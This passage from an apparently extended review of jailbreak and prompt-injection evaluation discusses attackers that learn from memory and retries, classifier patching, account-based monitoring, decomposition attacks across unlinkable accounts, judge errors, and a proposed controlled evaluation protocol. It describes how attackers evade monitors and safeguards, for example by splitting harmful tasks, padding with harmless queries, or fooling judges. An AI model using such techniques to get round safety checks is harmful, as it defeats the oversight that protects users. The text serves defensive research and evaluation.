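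The classifier lowered the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests attacked in the same way and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies, such as PAIR with misspelled and translated words. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of test, the success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and 1.3% when it had all the imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

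The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the new classifier to find a way around it. The method also depends on the service being able to recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that the method suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because a patch comes too late if a single answer can do great harm.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version, which updates a classifier sold by the security company Sangfor, a co-author of the study. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. Each update begins when staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, so the 16 to 24 hours appear to exclude the time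 needed to notice a new attack. A day is also a long time for an automated attacker, since MemoAttack's entire practice stage took only 1,145 attempts.

Other systems may need more rounds. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier that keeps training as new attacks arrive, reached its best performance after a median of two update steps per wave of attacks, but the slowest wave took 38.

*CAITLYN* (2026) tests a defense against an attacker who adapts to it. An AI agent writes rules to detect prompt injections, and the attacker reads the rules and rewrites the injections to avoid them. Of 113 injections that the rules had blocked, 38 got through after rewriting. One more update caught all 38, but it raised the share of harmless inputs blocked from 0.4% to 2.0%. The update was based on those same 38 injections, so the test does not show how well it would handle the next rewrite. If every round added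 as many false alarms, the defender could run only a few rounds before the rules blocked too many harmless inputs.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender a memory much like the attacker's. After each conversation, a judge model checks whether the answer was harmful. If it was, the system writes a rule describing what to check for next time. With each new request, the target receives the three most relevant rules and any broader rules that cover them. The table shows AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on HarmBench without a defence, with the fixed classifier Llama Guard 3, and with this learning defence.

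| Target | No defence | Fixed classifier | Learning defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.3% | 29.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 16.6% | 10.4% |

The learning defence started with no rules, so its scores include the attacks it learned from. Its gain was large on the weakest target and much smaller on Kimi K3, where SafeHarbor, a defence that looks up existing safety rules, reached 12.2%. The learning defence also had a judge check every completed conversation. A deployed service that misses some of its failures would learn less.

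### Looking at users instead of single queries

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on biology questions that strong models refuse and weak ones cannot answer. GPT-5 answered 1% of these questions correctly when asked directly and 51% through the paper's best decomposition attack.

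Llama Guard 3, which screened each query separately, had an AUROC of 0.60 on decomposed questions, little better than chance. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then kept a record of each user's most suspicious queries, up to 30, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two judging models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller. Attackers can weaken the method by sending many harmless queries in between, which makes the service flag more innocent users for every attacker it catches.

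Monitoring a whole conversation can also fail against ordinary jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm across each conversation. In 6,000 conversations, it missed 2,220 of the 2,526 that ended in a successful jailbreak. It flagged 12% of the successful conversations and 15% of the others, so an alarm did not indicate that an attack had worked. The monitor relies on each turn looking slightly worse than the last, but role-play attacks can stay polite throughout.

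### How long an account lasts

Even an unreliable detector can limit an attacker if the service closes an account after enough flags. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and, independently, triggers a flag with probability *q*, and the service closes the account at the *m*-th flag.

An attempt that neither succeeds nor draws a flag changes nothing, so the outcome depends on whether a success or a flagged failure comes first. Let *z* = 1 − *p*. A flagged failure has probability *qz* on each attempt, and the probability that one comes before any success is

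qz / (p + qz) = qz / (1 − (1 − q)z).

The attacker leaves with nothing only if this happens *m* times in a row. The chance of at least one success before closure is therefore

1 − (qz / (1 − (1 − q)z))ᵐ.

With *p* = 1%, *q* = 10% and *m* = 5, the result is about 38%, and the account lasts 50 attempts on average. A one-shot evaluation would report 1%, and a test with unlimited attempts would approach 100%, so neither would describe this service accurately. The 38% includes successes on the attempt that closes the account. If the service withholds every flagged answer, the figure drops to 35%.

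An attacker who opens five accounts has, in effect, 25 flags to use up instead of five. An attacker who has already learned useful lessons elsewhere starts with a higher *p*. The table compares these advantages with a fivefold improvement in detection. Every case allows five flags per account.

| Case | *p* | *q* | One account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 10% | 38% | 91% |
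| Attacker brings lessons | 5% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Service detects more | 1% | 50% | 10% | 39% |
| Both | 5% | 50% | 39% | 92% |

Raising *p* from 1% to 5% almost exactly cancels the fivefold improvement in detection, because the result depends mainly on the ratio of *p* to *q*. An attacker can also learn to look less suspicious. If *p* stays at 1% but *q* falls from 10% to 2%, a single account succeeds 87% of the time. Practice on an open model draws no flags, and some of what the attacker learns there carries over to other models.

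The two advantages also reinforce each other, because an attacker whose account is closed keeps what they learned from it. If the attacker fails on the first account but learns enough to raise *p* to 5% on the second, the chance of success over both accounts is 93%, compared with 62% if they learn nothing.

Account limits are more effective against an attacker who needs many answers. Even with a jailbreak that always works, an attacker who is flagged on 10% of attempts gets an average of 50 answers per account. Account limits also hinder attacks that take many queries to develop. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that needed about 660,000 queries and drew many flags. At 50 attempts per account, that many queries would require about 13,200 accounts.

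The model treats flags as independent, whereas a real classifier may flag one style of attack nearly every time and another almost never. It also leaves out legitimate users. If the service wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, a legitimate customer collects a fifth flag after 1,250 requests on average. At 2.0%, the average is 250. If flags were permanent, the service would eventually close the accounts of its busiest customers, so it has to let flags expire or have someone review them.

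### Attackers the service cannot link

The number of accounts matters only if the service cannot tell that they belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who splits a harmful task across accounts that the service cannot link. The same set of requests could come from one attacker who combines the answers or from several people who never meet, and the service cannot tell which from the requests alone. A defence can still work against a fixed attack with no retries if legitimate users who ask similar questions have long-standing, recognisable accounts, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out.

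Retries remove that protection. On 91 tasks, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time. The success rate rose to 99.4% when the attacker used Thompson sampling to learn from which requests the service allowed or blocked. Sun and colleagues allowed the defence to block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten policies they tested either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. The result applies to tasks that an attacker can divide into permissible parts, and not every harmful task can be divided this way. For those that can, they conclude that a service needs a safeguard beyond better analysis of requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

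Attackers can also share what they learn without sharing accounts. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool could benefit from its maker's experience without finding a jailbreak themselves.

A defender that learns what normal traffic looks like can learn to treat an attack as normal. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attackers who use many accounts to copy a model's abilities. Every detector in the study became much worse at finding such a campaign when it grew slowly during the weeks in which the monitors were learning what was normal.

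## What the cases have in common and how far their numbers can be compared

Every success rate in these studies depends on the attacker, the target, the number of attempts and the judge. Few of the studies match on all four, so ranking their headline figures would mean little. Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the researchers kept at least some of these the same. The table sorts the main comparisons by what gave the attacker its advantage. Percentages are shares of requests or test scenarios unless otherwise noted.

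| Source of the gain | Case and target | What the attacker kept | Held fixed | Change measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Nguyen and colleagues: Llama 2 7B | Nothing | Wording of each request | 0% to 50% with 100 tries | 50 requests, unvalidated judge |
| Feedback | *Adaptive Adversaries*: agents in three scenarios | Its inputs and the answers, within one run | 15 attempts per run | 0 of 36 runs to 13 of 36 | The record also prevents repeats |
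| Memory | MemoAttack: Qwen3.5 | Skills and their success records | Attacker model, judge, requests, 80-attempt limit | 72.0% to 93.3% | Near-copies among the requests |
| Memory | AutoRedTeamer: GPT-4o | Record of which attacks worked | Rest of the system | 43% to 69% | Without memory, it did worse than PAIR alone |
| Memory | *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*: 15 open-weight models | Which of 70 jailbreaks worked | Jailbreaks, one attempt per request | 37 points above random choice | Plain requests already succeeded 44% of the time |
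| Human expertise | FAR.AI's leaderboard: Gemini 3.1 Pro | A red-teamer's sense of what works | 67 techniques, static attacks | 1.8% of attacks to 46% were universal jailbreaks | One red-teamer |
| Knowledge of the defence | Nasr and colleagues: MELON on Llama 3.3 70B | MELON's paper and code | Search method | 76% to 95% | One defence on one model |
| Several | AutoDAN-Turbo: GPT-4-1106-turbo | Library of strategies | Total iterations | 51.7% (best rival) to 88.5% | Practice on the test requests |
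| Several | Nasr and colleagues: PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best inputs of the current search | Scenarios | 0% to 71% | One attempt against up to 800 |
| Several | Franco: Claude Opus 4.8 | Answers and scores for the current request | Requests, final judges | 3.0% (one persuasive input) to 8.5% (tree search) | Different methods as well as budgets |
| None (the defender learned) | Claude Fable 5's new classifier | Nothing | The reported technique | Over 99% blocked | The attacker did not adapt |

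### Sorting the gains by source

Extra attempts can help an attacker about as much as learning does. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, learning which jailbreak to use added 37 points with one attempt per request. Trying five jailbreaks on each request instead of one added as many as 36 points for some of the algorithms. If a study changed both at once, readers could wrongly attribute the whole gain to either one.

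In the same study, the measured gain from experience depends heavily on the control. When the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks, several algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time with the ten that remained. That was about 30 points better than random choice, which fell to about 20%, but only about 6 points better than plain requests, which succeeded 44% of the time. Most of what the attacker had learned was therefore to avoid jailbreaks that lowered the success rate.

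*Adaptive Adversaries* has the cleanest test of feedback, because both groups of attackers had the same number of attempts and only one group could see what had happened so far. MemoAttack, AutoRedTeamer and PIMiner each ran with and without memory, and their success rates were 18 to 26 points lower without it. These drops are similar partly by luck, since MemoAttack's gain from memory was much larger with a smaller budget.

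There is less evidence on human expertise and knowledge of the defence. The table has one controlled comparison for each, although *Claudini* and *AgenticRed* also found that agents made less progress when they started with fewer published attacks. The units also differ, since FAR.AI counts attacks that pass a threshold and *Claudini* measures how well an optimiser does. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a red-teamer's experience is worth more than a stored library.

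The best-known results, those of AutoDAN-Turbo and of Nasr and colleagues, show that a weak test can badly underestimate an attacker. They don't show how much of the difference comes from experience, because they combine its effect with those of other factors.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where nobody would choose between two treatments by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other.

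Unequal budgets violate this condition and can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B, one that places the request inside a piece of fiction and another that repeatedly rewords it. The fiction attack got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rewording got five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When each attack was limited to five answers per request, fiction succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. Rewording also had only one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

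If an attacker has memory, researchers must also decide whether to count its practice towards the budget. MemoAttack's limit of 80 attempts per request excludes practice, but well before the end of the 150 test requests, practice had saved more attempts than it used. The exclusion therefore does not explain MemoAttack's advantage.

The average number of attempts also depends on how researchers count failures. According to Zhang and colleagues, MemoAttack used 20% fewer attempts than AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen3.5 if the average covers only each attacker's successes, and 39% fewer if every failure counts as 80 attempts. Averaging only successes can make a weak attacker look efficient, because it leaves out the hard requests on which that attacker failed.

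Practice on the test requests is a separate problem. AutoDAN-Turbo practised on the same requests it was tested on, and MemoAttack probably practised on near-copies. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* is less exposed to this problem. It removed nine test requests that also appeared in the data used for practice and tuning. Near-copies may remain, but Thompson sampling does not use the text of a request, so it could not have learned an answer to any particular one.

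A success also means little if the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published test, in which the best jailbreak had succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

### What judges count as a success

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so an answer could comply in form and still be useless. The StrongREJECT judge therefore scores quality as well as willingness. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula as

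score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. An answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both scores 0, the same as a refusal.

The choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria counted 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English. An attacker that relied on the phrase check would have stored such translations in its memory as successes.

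The judges differed in more than strictness. A trained classifier scored the translation attacks at 62.7% and the fiction attack at zero, while the StrongREJECT-style judge scored the fiction attack at 37.3%. Determining which judge was right would require human labels for the individual answers, which the study did not collect.

Even a judge with the same accuracy on two models can create a false difference between them. If α is the true success rate on single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

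TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the second, it is 46%.

Estimates of how often judges err vary widely. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four open models, and people agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.) On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But in *GuidedBench* (2025), three language models agreed with two human experts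 on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 answers, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (93.4%).

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their answers. *GuidedBench* sampled at random, which would normally include many plain refusals that any judge can recognise. If 90% of answers were that easy and a judge guessed on the rest, it would still agree with people 95% of the time, even though an attack success rate depends heavily on the other 10%.

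Newer judges still disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two recent judge models differed by about 30% on each of two targets. On Franco's panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of 6,840 answers harmful, while the other four judges each rated between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. About 47% of the answers got the four votes needed to count as jailbreaks, so most of those must have qualified without Gemini's vote. A panel limits the influence of one unusual judge, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and people disagreed with them.

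### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A long search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, an attack that draws 80 harmless answers to a request has a 55% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) of recording a false success. Such errors favour whichever attacker makes more attempts, so they can hide the value of memory. MemoAttack made more than twice as many attempts without its memory, so that version had more chances of a false success.

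Errors that follow a pattern instead make experience look more valuable than it is, because an attacker with memory can learn to exploit them. MemoAttack might have done this with its shared judge. AutoDAN-Turbo could also learn to exploit its scorer's errors, but Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by measuring the final results with a separate classifier.

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. This is too severe when a request has several flagged answers, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is genuine, but the reversal still shows that the original ranking was unreliable.

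Attacks that use feedback can have the same problem. Before review by Franco's panel, PAIR appeared to succeed on about 49% of its requests to Opus 4.8 and tree search on about 16%, as calculated from the share of flagged answers that the panel upheld. After review, the rates were 7.7% and 8.5%. PAIR could make up to 96 attempts per request, four times as many as tree search, although the attacks may also have used different scorers. Because PAIR stops when its scorer flags a success, a false alarm can also end a search that would have found a real jailbreak.

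### Attackers that drift or refuse

An attacker model can also be too weak to benefit from experience. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks after GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write them. In early trials of up to 30 turns, the trained attacker began to stray from its task after about 15. It copied the target's polite tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to training on single-turn examples.

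The main experiment limited conversations to ten turns, and the attacker had instructions not to copy the target's tone. There were 15 conversations, one for each of five requests to each of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first turn. This could mean that the opening matters more than persistence, or only that this attacker was bad at persisting.

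The attacker also refused to write an attack three times, each time against Gemini. Each refusal used up a turn and made Gemini look slightly safer than it was. The effect was probably small, since the reported averages imply that Gemini's conversations had 41 turns in all.

The three targets also served as judges and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The two versions of the study differ on whether the judges saw the earlier conversation. In the four-author version, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues report that pairs of judges gave identical scores 41% to 60% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm (1) or soft (2), and all three judges agreed on the four jailbreaks. Such disagreements hardly affect a count of successes, but they could mislead an attacker that learns from small changes in score, because it could mistake noise for progress.

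Judges can miss successful attacks as well as report false ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate manipulation made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe. An attacker that learns from such a judge would discard strategies that work.

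The target also has to leave the attacker room to improve, and GALA's target did not. Zhang and colleagues chose MemoAttack's targets partly because existing attacks still failed on them fairly often. That made a gain easier to detect, but it also means the 21 points were measured on models of moderate difficulty. On a much harder target, Claude Opus 4.5, PIMiner rarely succeeded even with its full memory.

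## How an evaluation can include an attacker that learns

MemoAttack's ablation comes closest to measuring what experience adds to an attack, but many of its requests were near-copies of each other, the judge that scored the attacks also guided the search, and the targets never changed. Evaluators can avoid these problems by setting the rules before the attacker starts.

### Rules to settle before practice

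The evaluators should first specify which configuration of a model they are testing, because a result for one may not hold for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, because of the safety instructions there, than through the programming interface without instructions.

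The rules should also list what the attacker knows at the start and what it may keep. It might begin with published jailbreaks, a description of the defence, or a library built on another model. During practice it might store whole inputs, descriptions of strategies, or a record of which ones worked. If the service closes accounts, the rules should set how many the attacker gets.

Next, the evaluators divide the requests into a practice set and a test set. A random split is not enough if the collection contains near-copies, because one copy can land on each side. It is safer to group requests by meaning and assign whole groups. Near-copies within the test set cause a different problem, since they make the results look more certain than they are. If *n* requests fall into groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

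n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent requests. With 150 requests in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 75.

After practice, the evaluators freeze the attacker's memory. If the attacker kept learning during the test, the outcome of one request would affect the next, and the result would depend on the order of the requests. A real attacker would keep learning, so the test may underestimate what it could do.

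### The control without memory

The control is the same attacker with its memory erased before every request. It uses the same model, instructions and scorer. It should also get the same total number of attempts, because otherwise the attacker with memory gets extra attempts for practice. If practice took *P* attempts and there are *T* test requests, the control gets *P/T* extra attempts per test request.

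If the attacker made 1,500 practice attempts, the control should get 100 extra attempts per request when the attacker has 15 requests, and one when it has 1,500. If the attacker inherits a finished library, the control should get no extra attempts. Evaluators can make both comparisons from one run of the control by using its log to count only the successes that came within the shorter limit. This works as long as the limit doesn't affect how the search chooses its attempts.

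The attacker needs a scorer to guide its search, but a different judge should decide the final result, and the attacker should never see that judge's decisions. Each version of the attacker should submit only one answer per request, so that making more attempts doesn't give it more chances to be wrongly judged successful. People should check a random sample of submitted answers from each version without knowing which version produced them.

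### An example with 100 practice and 150 test requests

Suppose an attacker may make up to 20 attempts per request and uses 1,500 attempts to practice on 100 requests. The control may make up to 30 attempts on each of the 150 test requests, so both versions have a maximum of 4,500 attempts in total. The table gives three invented results that the evaluators would report.

| Result | Limit per request | Successes | ASR over requests (95% interval) | Attempts in the test |
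|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no memory | 1 | 6 of 150 | 4.0% (1.8% to 8.5%) | 150 |
| Per-request search | 30 | 60 of 150 | 40.0% (32.5% to 48.0%) | 3,420 |
| Search after practice | 20 | 84 of 150 | 56.0% (48.0% to 63.7%) | 1,992 |

Evaluators can take the one-attempt result from the control's first attempts, without running extra queries. If they also log the practised attacker's attempts, they can see whether memory helps on the first attempt or, as with AutoDAN-Turbo, only later.

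The intervals for the two searches meet at 48%, so the difference looks borderline. But both searches attacked the same requests, and a paired comparison is more sensitive. Suppose both succeeded on 51 requests and both failed on 57. The practised attacker alone succeeded on 33, and the control alone on 9. McNemar's test uses only the 42 requests on which the outcomes differ. If practice made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 9, in either direction, is

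2 × [C(42,0) + C(42,1) + … + C(42,9)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.0003,

where C(42,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from 42. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

The gain from practice is (33 − 9)/150, or 16 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is approximately

16 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(33 + 9 − (33 − 9)²/150) / 150,

which runs from 7.9 to 24.1 points. If the test requests came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 4.6 to 27.4 points.

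Suppose the control's log shows 51 successes within 20 attempts, or 34%. Practice then raises the success rate by 22 percentage points for somebody who inherits the library and by 16 for somebody who has to build it. Counting practice, the attacker with memory used 3,492 attempts, about as many as the control's 3,420, but it needed 42 attempts per success, compared with the control's 57. An attacker that inherits the library needs 24.

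To draw a learning curve, the evaluators can save copies of the memory during practice and run each copy on the same test requests. With a limit of 20 attempts, the ASR might be 34%, 43%, 51% and 56% after 0, 25, 50 and 100 practice requests. Because the test requests are the same at every point, the rise cannot be due to differences in their difficulty, which might have affected the results of MemoAttack's 400-request run. The curve is still rising at the end, so an attacker with more practice would probably do better than 56%.

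McNemar's test doesn't account for the chance that another practice run could have produced a better or worse library. The evaluators should repeat practice at least three times, each time starting with an empty memory and putting the requests in a different order. If the runs led to 84, 71 and 90 successes, publishing only the 84 would hide most of the uncertainty.

A very robust target needs a larger test. If the practised attacker alone succeeded on five requests and the control alone on none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If neither succeeded on any of the 150 requests, the true ASR at that limit could still be as high as 2%. The evaluators would then need more requests, a higher limit, or a measure of effort such as the expert hours that AISI reports.

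### Testing new and patched models

The evaluators next try the frozen library on a model that the attacker has never practised on, and run the control on that model too. Liu and colleagues did not run this control when they moved AutoDAN-Turbo's library to new targets. In CAISI's analysis, attacks developed on robust models transferred best, so the attacker should practise on the most robust target available.

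The developer receives the successful attacks from practice and has a fixed time to patch the model or its filters. The attacks from the test stay private so that the developer can't block those exact inputs. Evaluators then test the patched version against the frozen library and the control, after which the attacker resumes practice.

Suppose the patch lowers the ASR of the frozen library from 56% to 20% and that of the control from 40% to 36%. The developer has blocked the stored strategies but barely improved the model's resistance to new ones. The frozen library now does worse than the control because it keeps steering the attacker towards strategies that no longer work. The evaluators should then measure how many attempts the attacker needs to get back to 56%. If it needs 500 and the patch took a day, patching alone will not keep up with an automated attacker. The evaluators should also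 count how many harmless requests the target refuses before and after the patch.

### What existing guidance requires

US government evaluators used part of this design in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes prompt-injection tests on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, a red team developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and Slack.

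This is good evidence that a short period of practice on a target can make an old score meaningless. The test didn't measure the effect of memory separately, because it had no control in which the same people attacked each task from scratch. It was also split by the users' tasks, so the attacker's aims may have been the same in both halves. If they were, the result shows transfer to new settings more than to new harmful requests.

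CAISI also recommends repeated attempts. Across five harmful tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and CAISI advises reporting each task's rate as well as the average. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program both count as one success, though the second does far more damage.

The UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is more general. It sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and argues that clear problem statements speed up progress on safeguards, as they have elsewhere in machine learning. For an attacker with memory, a clear problem statement would have to specify what the attacker may store and whose experience it may use.

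AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a way to connect such tests to a release decision. It presents an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) by Clymer and colleagues (2025), who use the effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards to estimate the risk of misuse.

Memory could change such an estimate a great deal. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and the number still trying halves with every ten hours of work. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, about 62 of them will keep trying long enough to find it. If somebody shares it and the others can learn to use it in an hour, about 933 will keep trying long enough to use it. A red team should therefore measure both the time to find an attack and the time to reuse one.

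MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, takes a different approach. In its October 2025 draft benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe, a program applies a fixed set of known jailbreak tactics to 1,200 requests. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

share of harmless answers to plain requests − share of harmless answers under attack.

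These shares averaged 79.9% and 60.1% across 39 open-weight models. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack.

The gap is an average over all the tactics, including the weak ones. Every tactic but one lowered at least one model's share of harmless answers by more than 30 points, so an attacker who knew which tactic suited a model could do much better than the average. MLCommons could estimate how much better without sending another query, because it already has the result of every tactic on every request. It could pick the best tactic for each model on half of the requests and measure that tactic's success on the other half. Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

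The draft benchmark's judge was also inaccurate. On a sample of attacked requests, it missed 17.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. It labeled 39.9% of answers under attack as harmful, but at those error rates the true share would be about 19%.

A full version was due in early 2026, but in February MLCommons (2026) published a methodology and stressed that it was not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they had not yet measured the judge's reliability on each type of attack, so model scores could have misled readers. Their method sorts each attack into exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model. It also requires that others can audit the attack code and that every model is tested with and without attacks.

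Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn attacks, and the target starts each exchange with no memory of earlier ones. Neither rule prevents the attacker from learning between requests. An evaluator could keep both rules and still compare a fixed set of attacks with an attacker that chooses among them after practice, as *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* did.

In Cisco's advice to companies that deploy models, Conley and Chang suggest publishing the attack success rate for each family of attack with every release and holding back a release that does worse on the most important families. They also suggest manual review for any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. In their own results, this rule would flag GPT-5.4, with a gap of 22 points, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only 9 points. A threshold in percentage points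 can miss a large relative increase when a model's initial rate is low.

### Repeated attempts in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of new models, have begun to include results for repeated prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate was close to this after ten attempts but far lower after 100, so many cases were vulnerable within ten attempts, while a large group was far more resistant.

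The Opus 4.6 card breaks results down by number of attempts, type of interface and whether extra safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the browser scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker could create, the true success rate across all such scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

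These cards make it hard to follow progress over a longer period because the results stop at 100 attempts for one model, 200 for another and 15 for a third. If developers always reported 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the same test, readers could compare models. The number of attempts also measures only the attacker's persistence. To show the effect of experience, developers would have to report whether the attacker had practised on the model and how it scored with that practice erased.

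Some of Anthropic's tests probably involve experienced attackers. One of its system cards has separate sections for outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers on different interfaces, and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks. Because bounty hunters can use what they learned from earlier attempts, a bounty is closer to real conditions than an automated search that starts with no experience. However, it has no control group of attackers without memory of earlier attempts.

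### Cost, choice of attacker and stored attacks

An obvious objection to this protocol is how much work it takes. In the example, practice and the two searches take 6,912 attempts, 46 times as many as a test that sends each of the 150 requests once. Adding two more practice runs, two more points on the learning curve, an unseen model and a patched version with renewed practice would bring the total to just under 40,000, still fewer than the 60,000 attempts per model in the first round of FAR.AI's fixed test. But each attempt takes more compute, because the attacker model and its scorer also have to run. Somebody also has to build the attacker and check the judge.

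The result also depends on the attacker. GALA's success rate fell by 36 points when a weaker model wrote its attacks, so a low score may only mean that the evaluators chose a weak attacker. They should try at least two attackers, select the stronger one on the practice requests, and treat its score as a minimum for what real attackers could achieve. Fixed tests have the same problem. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend critically on the choice of tactics.

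Reproducibility is a more serious difficulty. A fixed test can send identical inputs to every model, but a learning attacker takes a different path each time, and the developer may change a closed model between runs. Another laboratory will not get the same 84 successes, but it should get a similar range of results over several practice runs if the first laboratory publishes the attacker's code, the exact model versions, the requests and the budgets. The evaluators can also save every input and replay it later as a static attack, which lets others check individual successes but not how well the attacker learns.

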